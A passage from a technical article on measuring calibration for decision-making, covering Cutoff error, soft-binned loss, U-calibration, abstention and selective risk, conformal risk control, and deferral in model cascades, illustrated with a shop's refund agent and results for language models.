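while the best rule based on the same scores would lose nothing. The loss stays at 3/8 however small the shift is. In dollars it is $9,000, or twice what the shop would lose by paying everyone.

The scores here are in completely reversed order, so checking the AUROC would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't reveal every such problem. If the refunds that were due scored 0.751 and the others 0.749, the AUROC would be 1. Yet for a $48 lamp, with a threshold of 0.76, the agent would refuse all 400 requests and cause 300 avoidable complaints.

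Hartline and colleagues found that adding random noise is a partial remedy for scores that are already close to calibrated. The noise blurs 0.749 and 0.751 together, so the decision-maker treats them nearly alike. It has to be wide enough to hide tiny differences, but wider noise moves the scores further from the truth. With the best balance, a distance of ε from calibration becomes an ECE and a CDL of order √ε, so a distance of 0.0001 would give a loss on the order of 0.01. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method of adjusting the scores one by one can guarantee a better order.

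### Cutoff Calibration Error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure between ECE and the distance from calibration. Their Cutoff Calibration Error looks at intervals of scores instead of single values:

Cutoff = max over intervals I of | (1/N) × Σ (y − s) over the cases with s in I |

Here N is the number of all cases, s is the score and y is the outcome. In the lamp example, an interval containing only 0.751 has 100 requests with an error of −0.751 each, which gives 75.1/400, or about 0.188. An interval containing only 0.749 also gives about 0.188, and one containing both scores gives almost zero because the errors cancel. The Cutoff error is therefore 0.188.

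A decision-maker who trusts the scores loses at most twice the Cutoff error compared with any monotone rule, which is a rule that changes its action at only one score. Mistakes are again weighted by t and 1 − t. The bound holds because switching from one monotone rule to another changes the action on at most two intervals of scores, and the loss on each is no larger than the total error there. In the lamp example, the bound is 0.376, just above the actual loss of 3/8.

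Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to monotone rules by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The restriction also makes the measure possible to estimate. When scores have many decimals, almost every case has its own score, and one outcome is little evidence of the frequency at that score. ECE therefore can't be estimated without further assumptions, but Cutoff can, because it uses intervals of scores, which can contain many cases. The proved margin of error for Cutoff is cautious, at 0.22 for 10,000 graded cases and 95% confidence. The estimates were steadier in simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues, where their standard deviation was at most 0.016 with 1,000 cases.

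Two common recalibration methods differ in how far they can reduce the Cutoff error. Isotonic regression brings it toward zero as the number of labelled cases grows, whatever the data look like. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, so it may leave some error even with unlimited data if the true calibration curve has another shape.

Cutoff can miss errors that alternate in sign. Suppose an agent uses 100 equally common scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and the true frequency is 0.2 above the first score, 0.2 below the second, and so on. The errors nearly cancel within any interval, so the Cutoff error is only 0.002. At a threshold of 0.5, recalibrating each score separately would save 0.033 per case, about eight times the bound for monotone rules. Moving a single cut-off can't achieve this saving because the calibration curve dips.

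### Rounding the scores before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that if people act on the exact scores, no measure can both cover every rule and be estimated from data. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and are perfectly calibrated. In any sample, each forecast occurs only once, so someone could use hindsight to replace each forecast with 1 if it rained that day and 0 if it didn't. For the person who earns 1 − (a − y)², this would raise earnings by at least 1/9 per day, and by about 0.24 on average, however large the sample. A measure that covers every such replacement must therefore be large on the sample, even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

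Their solution is to have the decision-maker round the score first. On a grid of multiples of 1/m, a score goes up or down at random to one of its two neighbours, with chances that keep its average unchanged. With m = 8, a score of 0.82 becomes 0.875 with probability 0.56 and 0.75 otherwise. Many cases now share each value, so one can estimate how often the outcome occurs there. Let π_j be the share of cases that land on j/m and q_j the frequency of the outcome among them. The soft-binned loss for this grid is

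SCDL_m = max over i of [ Σ_{j ≤ i} π_j × (q_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j > i} π_j × (i/m − q_j)₊ ]

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each i stands for a threshold between i/m and (i+1)/m. The first sum collects the cases that fall below the threshold although their true frequency is above it, and the second collects the opposite mistakes. A fine grid gives less reliable estimates and a coarse one loses detail, so the final measure, SCDL, uses the power of two for m that makes the larger of SCDL_m and 1/m as small as possible.

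Someone who rounds to the matching grid and then trusts the result has a swap regret of at most 2 × SCDL + 2/m, for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This guarantee is weak for any particular decision. With an SCDL of 0.02, the grid has m = 64 and the bound is 0.071, or $5.34 per kettle request. Rounding also discards information. In the lamp example, rounding to multiples of 1/32 puts nearly all the scores at 0.75, so the shop pays almost everyone and still loses about $4,640, down from $9,000.

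SCDL needs fewer labels than ECE. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the estimation error takes four times as many cases for SCDL and eight times as many for ECE with the best number of bins. The experiments are less clearly in SCDL's favour. Bairaktari and colleagues fitted a simple model to simulated data, then reversed its predictions by replacing each p with 1 − p. After the reversal, Cutoff no longer tracked the regret at a threshold of 0.35. SCDL tracked it moderately well, but ECE tracked it better.

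### U-calibration, a lower standard

All of these measures compare a decision-maker with someone who knows what each score really means. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) sets a weaker standard, which is that nobody who trusts the forecasts should do much worse than if they had taken the best single action every time. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, call the shortfall relative to that action external regret. The U-calibration error is the largest external regret over all decisions with bounded payoffs.

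Calibration is enough to meet this standard. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when payoffs are between −1 and 1, external regret is at most four times the calibration error. But calibration isn't necessary, as an example from Hu and Wu shows. Half the days are rainy, and a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain on every dry day and 75% on every rainy one. The ECE is 0.25, but anyone who trusts these forecasts does at least as well as with a constant forecast of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero.

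A good average score on another measure is not a substitute for good calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, for an event that happens half the time. The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Each round, a bettor takes one of two sides of a bet. The first side gains 0.9 if the event happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and the second side loses 0.9 if the event happens and gains 0.1 if it doesn't. Always taking the first side earns an average of 0.4 per round, while following the forecasts earns only 0.3, because the bettor loses 0.9 whenever the event happens after a forecast of 0.

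Matching the best fixed action is a low standard for the shop. If 70% of kettle refunds are due, refusing everyone costs $52.50 per request and paying everyone costs $60. A U-calibrated agent only has to keep its cost from noticeably exceeding $52.50 per request. Decisions based on raw language model scores can still fail to meet this standard, as they did in the trivia experiment by Terven and colleagues.

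### Matching the standard to the deployment

A shop that runs its own agent and knows its prices can estimate regret at its own thresholds, so it doesn't need these general measures. A vendor needs them when it has to certify scores for buyers it doesn't know. If every buyer will pay refunds when the score is above some cutoff and refuse them below it, the Cutoff error is enough, and the vendor can estimate it without choosing bins. If buyers may choose among many actions, such as partial refunds of any size, SCDL gives a stronger guarantee, but the vendor must also tell them to round the scores.

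U-calibration suits a public forecast whose readers would otherwise rely on the overall frequency of the event. It is also a sensible minimum test for an agent. If a buyer would do better with one fixed action, the scores shouldn't control the decision. U-calibration is too weak where a buyer could easily recalibrate the scores and gain much more, because it doesn't count that missed gain as a loss. Low swap regret for everyone is harder to achieve, but Roth and Shi show that it doesn't require reducing ECE equally fast. Their method removes bias over selected groups of forecasts, not at every value.

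### Predicting losses before deployment

Calibrated scores can also predict what a rule will cost before anyone applies it. Errors that never change an action can still make this prediction wrong. Suppose the kettle requests are split evenly between the two overconfident scores from the previous section. Refunds are due on 70% of the requests scored 0.93 and 44% of those scored 0.75. The agent pays the first group and refuses the second. Based on the scores, the shop expects to lose 0.07 × $60 = $4.20 per payment and 0.75 × $15 = $11.25 per refusal, or $7.73 on average. It will actually lose $18 and $6.60, or $12.30 on average. Refusing the second group was the right decision, but its scores still led the shop to overestimate the loss from refusals.

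*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, by Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, defines the reliability gap as the difference between predicted and actual average loss. The paper studies forecasts of quantities, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. A hospital might schedule a new patient whenever a current one will probably leave within three days, and it wants to know beforehand how often this will leave beds empty or double-booked. Such forecasts are usually held to average calibration, which requires the actual stay to fall below the forecast's 10% point for 10% of patients, below its 50% point for half, and so on. Meeting this standard doesn't ensure that the hospital's estimate is right, because the forecast stays can be too short for the patients whose beds it fills and too long for the rest, with the errors cancelling overall.

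Threshold calibration requires that, for every threshold rule, average calibration hold separately in the group where the rule acts and the group where it doesn't. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a zero reliability gap, whatever weights the loss gives to false positives and false negatives. The loss is a weighted sum of these two error rates, and threshold calibration makes both predicted rates correct.

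The recalibration method finds the rule whose two groups have the largest calibration error, applies isotonic regression to each group, and repeats until the largest error is below a chosen limit ε, which takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds. On hospital data, the average-calibrated forecasts underestimated the loss of some scheduling rules and overestimated that of others, while the threshold-calibrated forecasts predicted it accurately over a range of rules. The guarantee covers only average losses, so forecasts that a hospital could use to set its budget could still be wrong about a particular patient.

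## Abstaining from an answer

When the refund agent abstains, it sends no decision and the request stays open. The kind of score it needs depends on the shop's rule for abstaining. If the shop fixes the share of requests the agent must answer, a ranking is enough. If the shop caps the rate of wrong answers, the agent also needs a cut-off fitted on labelled cases. If the shop sets a penalty for each wrong answer and lets the agent decide when answering is worthwhile, the agent needs calibrated probabilities.

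Coverage is the fraction of cases that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If a system answers 320 of 400 requests and gets 40 of those 320 wrong, its coverage is 320/400 = 0.8 and its selective risk is 40/320 = 0.125.

### A fixed coverage

If the shop wants 80% coverage, the agent answers the 320 requests with the highest scores. This selection depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration has no effect on the selective risk.

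To see how good an ordering could be, imagine an oracle that knows which of the agent's answers are right and sends those first. If the agent would be right on a fraction a of all requests, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

For an agent that is right 70% of the time, the oracle is always right up to a coverage of 0.7. It is right on 87.5% of its answers at a coverage of 0.8, and on 70% when it answers everything. Model B from the first section, which scored every right decision above every wrong one, matches the oracle's accuracy at every coverage. Model A, which gave every decision the same score, stays at 70% whatever its coverage.

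Rabanser and Papernot, who wrote *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between a system's accuracy and the oracle's the selective classification gap. They trace it to five causes:

- The outcome may be uncertain even given everything in the file, as when a photograph doesn't show whether the kettle broke in transit.
- The model may be too weak to find the right answer where one exists.
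- The scores may put the cases in the wrong order.
- A small test sample makes the measured gap differ from the true one by chance.
- Training may have stopped short of the best fit, or the inputs may have changed since.

The shop's two groups of customers illustrate the first and third causes. Suppose the agent drafts a payment for everyone, which is right for 90% of long-standing customers and 50% of new accounts, and gives every draft the same score. At a coverage of 0.5, the oracle is always right. Answering only the long-standing customers would give 90% accuracy, but picking at random among the tied scores gives 70%. The agent is therefore 30 percentage points below the oracle, with 20 points due to poor ranking and 10 due to uncertainty that no ordering of these customers could remove.

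The paper's formula gives an upper bound on the gap, so its parts can add up to more than the gap itself. Here they add up to 50 points, although the gap is 30, because the formula measures the uncertainty among the cases the system answers, which is 30 points. The five causes are more useful as a list of things to check than as an exact breakdown of the gap.

In the paper's tests of language models on a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap for Google's Gemma 3, averaged over all coverages, was 0.107 with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 with 12 billion. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the quarter of questions where people and models agreed most and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Disagreement can come from difficult questions as well as ambiguous ones, and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

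### Which remedies improve the order

Rabanser and Papernot tested three remedies on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using three image classifiers of increasing size. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. A method that relabels doubtful images during training narrowed the gap slightly. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks trained from different random starting points, narrowed it most. The five networks' predictions differ on some images, and these differences give new information about which answers are doubtful. But the ensemble takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

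The paper also describes a check for whether an ordering can be improved, which uses a small second network trained to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, this network predicted errors clearly better than either the plain or the temperature-scaled probabilities, so a distorted scale is very unlikely to fully explain their weaker performance. The network gained almost nothing over the ensemble. A shop could run the same check with a few thousand graded requests. If a simple error predictor beats the agent's score, the ordering can be improved.

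Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning typically leaves only about ten different scores. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that one classifier's AUROC on a ten-class image dataset was 0.921 before calibration, 0.758 after standard binning, and 0.847 after a version that bins only the top probability. That last version had the lowest calibration errors in the study, so anyone choosing a method by ECE would have picked it.

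Ties cause the damage, because the agent has to choose at random among requests with the same score. The paper recommends binning for calibration, but it recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression when the scores must rank cases for abstention. On the same classifier, isotonic regression left the AUROC between 0.919 and 0.923.

### A higher ECE with better abstention

In a recent family of language models, calibration and abstention moved in opposite directions. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) describes small Chinese models that choose from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message, and give a probability for each option without generating any text. Yan and Guo tested three sizes on 307,900 general, medical, legal and financial decisions, and ranked the decisions by the probability of the chosen option.

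| Parameters | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at 80% coverage | Average gap to the oracle | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 83.1% | 92.5% | 1.89% | 0.27% |
| 2 billion | 84.1% | 93.2% | 1.75% | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 86.0% | 94.7% | 1.48% | 1.00% |

The largest model had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) but was the best at abstaining. The average gap compares each model with an oracle of the same accuracy, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the largest model's advantage.

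The pooled ECE in the table is a poor guide to calibration as well as to abstention, because it makes the smallest model look better calibrated than it was. Yan and Guo corrected each model with a single temperature for all four subjects. This left the smallest model overconfident by 1.4 percentage points on general decisions and underconfident by 1.1 on medical and 2.0 on financial ones, and these errors largely cancelled when the subjects shared bins. Measured separately for each subject, ECE was lower for the largest model than for the smallest in medicine, law and finance. The largest model's ECE was higher only in the general subjects (2.9% against 1.7%), where its average selective risk was lower (7.7% against 9.8%).

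### A target error rate

A shop that caps the error rate on the cases its agent answers (the selective risk) must find a score cut-off that keeps the agent under the cap. Calibrated scores would be enough, because the average of 1 − s over the answered cases, where s is the score, is then the expected selective risk. If the scores aren't calibrated, the shop needs graded cases to place the cut-off.

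Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, finds a cut-off with a guarantee. Take n graded cases, and for each possible cut-off count the number k that the agent would have answered wrongly. Then choose the lowest cut-off for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers. With 399 graded requests and an α of 5%, k can be at most 19. The probability that the agent answers the next request wrongly is then at most 5%, however badly calibrated the scores are.

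To prove the bound, suppose we knew the outcomes of the new request and the 399 graded ones. We could then pick the lowest cut-off at which the agent answers at most 20 of these 400 wrongly. If the new request comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 400, so the agent answers it wrongly at that cut-off with a probability of at most 20/400. The cut-off we actually use is at least as high, because we count the new request as an error when choosing it. Raising the cut-off never adds wrong answers, so the bound still holds. The guarantee fails if the new requests differ from the graded ones, as they may after deployment.

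The 5% is a share of all requests, including those the agent doesn't answer. If it answers half of them, 10% of its answers could be wrong. The same proof doesn't work for selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, because raising the cut-off can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, which increases that rate.

The shop can cap selective risk directly by fixing a cut-off first and then testing it on fresh graded cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers above the cut-off are wrong, it needs 59 such answers with no errors, or 93 with at most one. If it tries several cut-offs on the same cases, each needs a stricter test, because one might pass by luck.

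A better ranking lets a model answer more decisions under the same cap on selective risk, the error rate among the decisions it answers. When answering 80% of decisions, the largest of the Chinese models had a selective risk of 5.3%, compared with 7.5% for the smallest.

### A stated penalty for errors

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns nothing. By the earlier formula for the decision threshold, the agent should answer when its probability p of being right is high enough:

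p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The rule is usually named after C. K. Chow, who also proved in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of abstention. When the true probabilities are known, the best rule for a fixed penalty therefore ranks cases in the same order as the best rule for a fixed coverage.

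Abstaining usually costs the shop money too. If a right answer gains the shop g dollars, a wrong one loses w and leaving the request open loses d, the agent should answer when p ≥ (w − d) / (w + g). With g = $5 and w = $45, the threshold is 0.9 if leaving the request open costs nothing. If it costs the shop $5 because the customer is annoyed, the threshold falls to 0.8.

The penalty also shows how low the selective risk has to be. Dividing the average score per question by 1 + λ, so that different penalties become comparable, gives

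normalised utility = coverage × (accuracy among answered cases − λ / (1 + λ)).

The average score is positive only if the selective risk is below 1 / (1 + λ), which is 9.1% for a penalty of 10 and 1% for a penalty of 100. At either penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 75% right therefore scores lower than one that never answers.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested how ten language models from 2025 decide when to abstain, using a procedure called RiskEval. The prompt gave the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer. It didn't give the confidence threshold for answering, so the models had to work it out. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, and from two easier sets.

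On Humanity's Last Exam, the abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty rose a thousandfold. Stated confidence didn't change either, nor should it have, since a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. Adding an instruction to use this confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The researchers then decided for the models when to abstain, counting every answer with a stated confidence below λ / (1 + λ) as an abstention. The table gives the normalised utility of six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

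| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Model decides | Rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

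Imposing the rule improved every model's score, but all ten stayed below zero, the score for never answering. The paper treats the improvement as evidence that the stated confidence is often useful. That conclusion is too strong at these penalties, because always abstaining, which ignores confidence, would have improved the scores even more.

The two columns of results separate two kinds of loss. Under the imposed rule, the model answers only when the expected gain is at least zero, so with calibrated scores the average can't fall below zero except by chance. Any loss that remains under the rule therefore comes from miscalibration. The improvement over the model's own decisions measures what it lost by not acting on its stated confidence. Nearly all of GPT-5 nano's loss came from not acting on its stated confidence. More than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss came from miscalibration, so the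 rule allowed many wrong answers that the model had given with very high confidence.

ECE doesn't predict how well the rule will work for a model. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same ECE, but the rule left GPT-5 nano's score close to zero and Gemini 3 Flash's well below it. GPT-5 nano's calibration errors were mostly harmless at high penalties, since an answer with a stated confidence of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.1 should be withheld whichever number is compared with the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident in the range where the thresholds fell.

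On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same models were better calibrated and more often right. Averaged over all penalties, nine of the ten had a positive utility even when they decided for themselves whether to answer, and the rule raised it by 0.02 to 0.11. The tenth, a small Gemma model with an ECE of 0.54, had a negative utility with or without the rule. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Gemini 3 Flash had a positive average over all penalties, at 0.005. With 128 questions per penalty, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

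### Whether models act on their own confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that language models use their confidence when they decide whether to answer, though RiskEval might suggest otherwise. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain, and recorded the probability it gave its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a prompt that urged caution.

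GPT-4o now abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Its chance of abstaining changed gradually around that point, falling by about 12 points for every 10-point increase in confidence.

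A gradual rule like this wastes much of the information in the scores. GPT-4o got 63.7% of all questions right in the first round. In the second, it left more than half unanswered and got 69.1% of the rest right, a small gain for so many abstentions. On similar questions its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If that held here, answering only the 434 questions with the highest confidence would have given at least 81% right. With 637 right and 363 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.90 means the wrong answer can score higher in at most about 23,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each error among the top 434 outranks every right answer outside them, so 82 errors would produce at least 23,370 such pairs, which is too many.

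To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's average internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model answered. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model used confidence to decide whether to answer.

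The intervention clearly controls abstention, but this division is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure of confidence included the probability of the abstain option, and the model always chose its most probable option, so a shift in this measure was almost certain to explain abstention. Abstaining more often also did little to filter out errors. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it answered a third of all questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%.

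In a last experiment, the researchers gave the models a threshold and told them to abstain below it. Both the threshold and the models' earlier confidence strongly predicted abstention, which seems to contradict RiskEval. The results probably differ partly because these models didn't have to derive the threshold from a penalty. The prompt's wording also mattered. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. Models can evidently act on their confidence, but a developer can't rely on this without testing the particular model and prompt.

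A model's stated confidence seems to track its readiness to commit to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they controlled for token probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's tendency to abstain when it reports low confidence is therefore poor evidence that the reported confidence is accurate. That confidence still needs to be checked against graded answers, even if training has rewarded honest reporting.

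### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it abstained. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

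These rates show how much the policy on guessing matters, but not which model is the most useful, because a model can lower its rate by withholding answers that would have been right. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly, and one guesses wrong on 59% of the rest while the other guesses wrong on 4%. The first has a selective risk of 37% and the second has one of 4%. The first does better than never answering only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.7 times the reward for a right one. For the second, the limit is 25 times the reward.

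## Handing a case to a person or another model

When the refund agent abstains, the request stays open. When it hands the request over, a clerk or a larger model decides it, and they can be wrong too. Let p be the probability that the agent's own decision is right, e the probability that the other party's would be right, and c the cost of asking, divided by what a wrong decision costs the shop. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the expected loss is lowest if the agent hands over when

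e − p > c.

If a wrong decision costs the shop $30 and a clerk's check costs $3, then c = 0.1. On a request where the agent is right with probability 0.8 and the clerk with probability 0.99, the check saves an average of 0.19 × $30 = $5.70, which is more than its $3 cost. On a request where both are right with probability 0.6, the check saves nothing on average, even though the agent's confidence is much lower.

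Now suppose the clerk has time for only one of these two requests. Sending the one with the lower confidence does not raise the expected number of right decisions, while sending the other raises it by 0.19. When the clerk can take only a fixed number of requests and all mistakes are equally serious, a ranking is enough, but it must rank the requests by e − p.

Two good rankings, one of the agent's chances and one of the clerk's, don't provide this. Suppose one request has p = 0.5 and e = 0.7, and another has p = 0.8 and e = 0.95. The differences are 0.20 and 0.15, so the first should go to the clerk. Squaring all four numbers leaves both rankings unchanged, but the differences become 0.24 and 0.26, and the second request goes instead. The two probabilities therefore have to be on the same scale. They don't both have to be calibrated, because if both are 0.1 too high, the errors cancel. If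 only the agent's are 0.1 too high, every difference is 0.1 too small, and the agent keeps requests that it should hand over.

The shop can also estimate the difference directly from requests that both the agent and a clerk have decided. Suppose that on 400 such requests, only the clerk was right on 60 and only the agent was right on 20. The other 320, which both got right or both got wrong, count as zero. The average difference is then (60 − 20)/400 = 0.10, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

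### When the model's own confidence is enough

Many systems ignore e and hand over a case whenever p is below a cut-off. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied this shortcut in cascades, where one model answers first and passes some cases to a second model that uses more compute. They prove that the shortcut does as well as the best rule, at every hand-over rate, if sorting the cases by p gives the same order as sorting them by p − e. This holds when the second model is equally accurate on every case. It also holds when the second model's accuracy falls as the first model's does, but more slowly.

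The shortcut can fail when the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the first model could recognise all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second was a larger network trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, considering the second model's confidence added little. When it was 4% or 2%, the shortcut sent the second model non-dog pictures that it was bad at recognising, and a rule comparing the two models' confidence was much more accurate.

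Noisy labels cause a similar problem. If the labels for some cases are essentially random, both models are at chance on them, so the cheap model has low confidence and passes them to the expensive model, which does no better. The shop would have this problem with photographs so blurred that neither the agent nor a clerk can tell whether the kettle is broken.

Running both models on every case would defeat the purpose of a cascade, so Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the difference from the first model's output alone. The target was 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. In the specialist and noisy-label settings, the network did better than plain confidence, but it could also overfit. When the specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, the specialist's advantage was harder to predict, and a network with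 hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did well on its training data but not on new pictures.

### Learning to defer to a person

The same idea can guide how the first model is trained. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", which trains a model on the true outcomes and a person's past decisions. For each training case, the loss is the model's loss if it decides and the person's loss if it defers. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that is unreliable on non-pigmented melanomas. A model that learned to abstain would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should decide them itself. They also show that learning to defer reduces to learning to abstain when the person's loss is the same on every case.

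Training a neural network to defer requires a smooth loss function to minimise. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) supplied one for problems with any number of classes. The loss treats "defer" as an extra class and rewards choosing it whenever the expert was right. It is consistent, which means that a flexible enough model with enough data will learn the best deferral rule.

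That guarantee covers the choice between deciding and deferring, but the probabilities behind the choice can still be poor. If the expert is right with probability e, the ideal output for "defer" is

d = e / (1 + e),

because the outputs for all the classes, including "defer", must sum to 1. Solving for e gives e = d / (1 − d). For a clerk who is right 80% of the time, d should be 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. If training leaves it at 0.55, the implied accuracy is 0.55/0.45 = 1.22, which is impossible. The agent may still defer correctly, since it only checks whether "defer" has the largest output. But it can't subtract a cost from a probability of 1.22, or tell a customer how likely the clerk is to be wrong.

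Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes of small photographs and 20% of the time on the other five. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test pictures, and capping those estimates at 1 still left an ECE of 7.58%. The researchers then replaced the shared set of outputs with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. This lowered the ECE to 3.01% without making the system less accurate, though the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1.

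Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) prove in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that any loss of this kind that treats "defer" symmetrically with the ordinary classes can produce impossible estimates. Their own loss models the ordinary class probabilities together and the expert's accuracy separately. They tested it on photographs in 100 classes, with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 of the classes and guessed on the rest. The old and new losses gave similar error rates, 18.7% and 19.3%, but the old one deferred about 60% of the pictures and the new one about 15%. When the system could defer at most 10%, the error rate was 59% with the old loss and 23% with the new one.

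The ECE of the expert estimates also fell, from 11.1% to 6.0%, but better calibration probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. With so few deferrals allowed, most errors come from the classifier, so the new loss must also have produced a better classifier.

Most of these experiments used simulated experts. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested deferral on real screening records in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, needs the diagnostic AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It learns at which scores the clinicians have been more accurate than the AI, and hands new cases with those scores to clinicians. The AI's scores don't need to be calibrated, because CoDoC learns this comparison from labelled cases.

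On records from a British breast screening programme, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbitrator, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. These tests used past cases, so they couldn't measure how clinicians would perform if a system chose which cases they saw.

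### Routing between language models

For cascades of language models, Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula that shows what a good score has to do. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the first and second models. Let A₁ be the AUROC of the first model's score for whether the first model is right, and A₂ the AUROC of the same score for whether the second model is right. Compared with passing on cases at random, and averaged over all hand-over rates, the score improves accuracy by

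a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½).

Suppose the refund agent is right on 70% of requests, a larger model is right on 90%, and A₁ is 0.8. If the agent's score doesn't predict the larger model's mistakes, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects how hard a request is for any model, A₂ might also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 0.063 − 0.027 = 0.036. A₁, the usual AUROC, is the same in both cases.

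Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight language models, including Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, and compared nine scores on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. The table shows the gains for three of the scores. The first is the average certainty of the model's token predictions, which needs no training. The other two come from regressions on a numerical representation of the prompt and answer. One predicts whether the current model is right, and the other predicts the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one.

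| Benchmark | Token certainty | Trained on correctness | Trained on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
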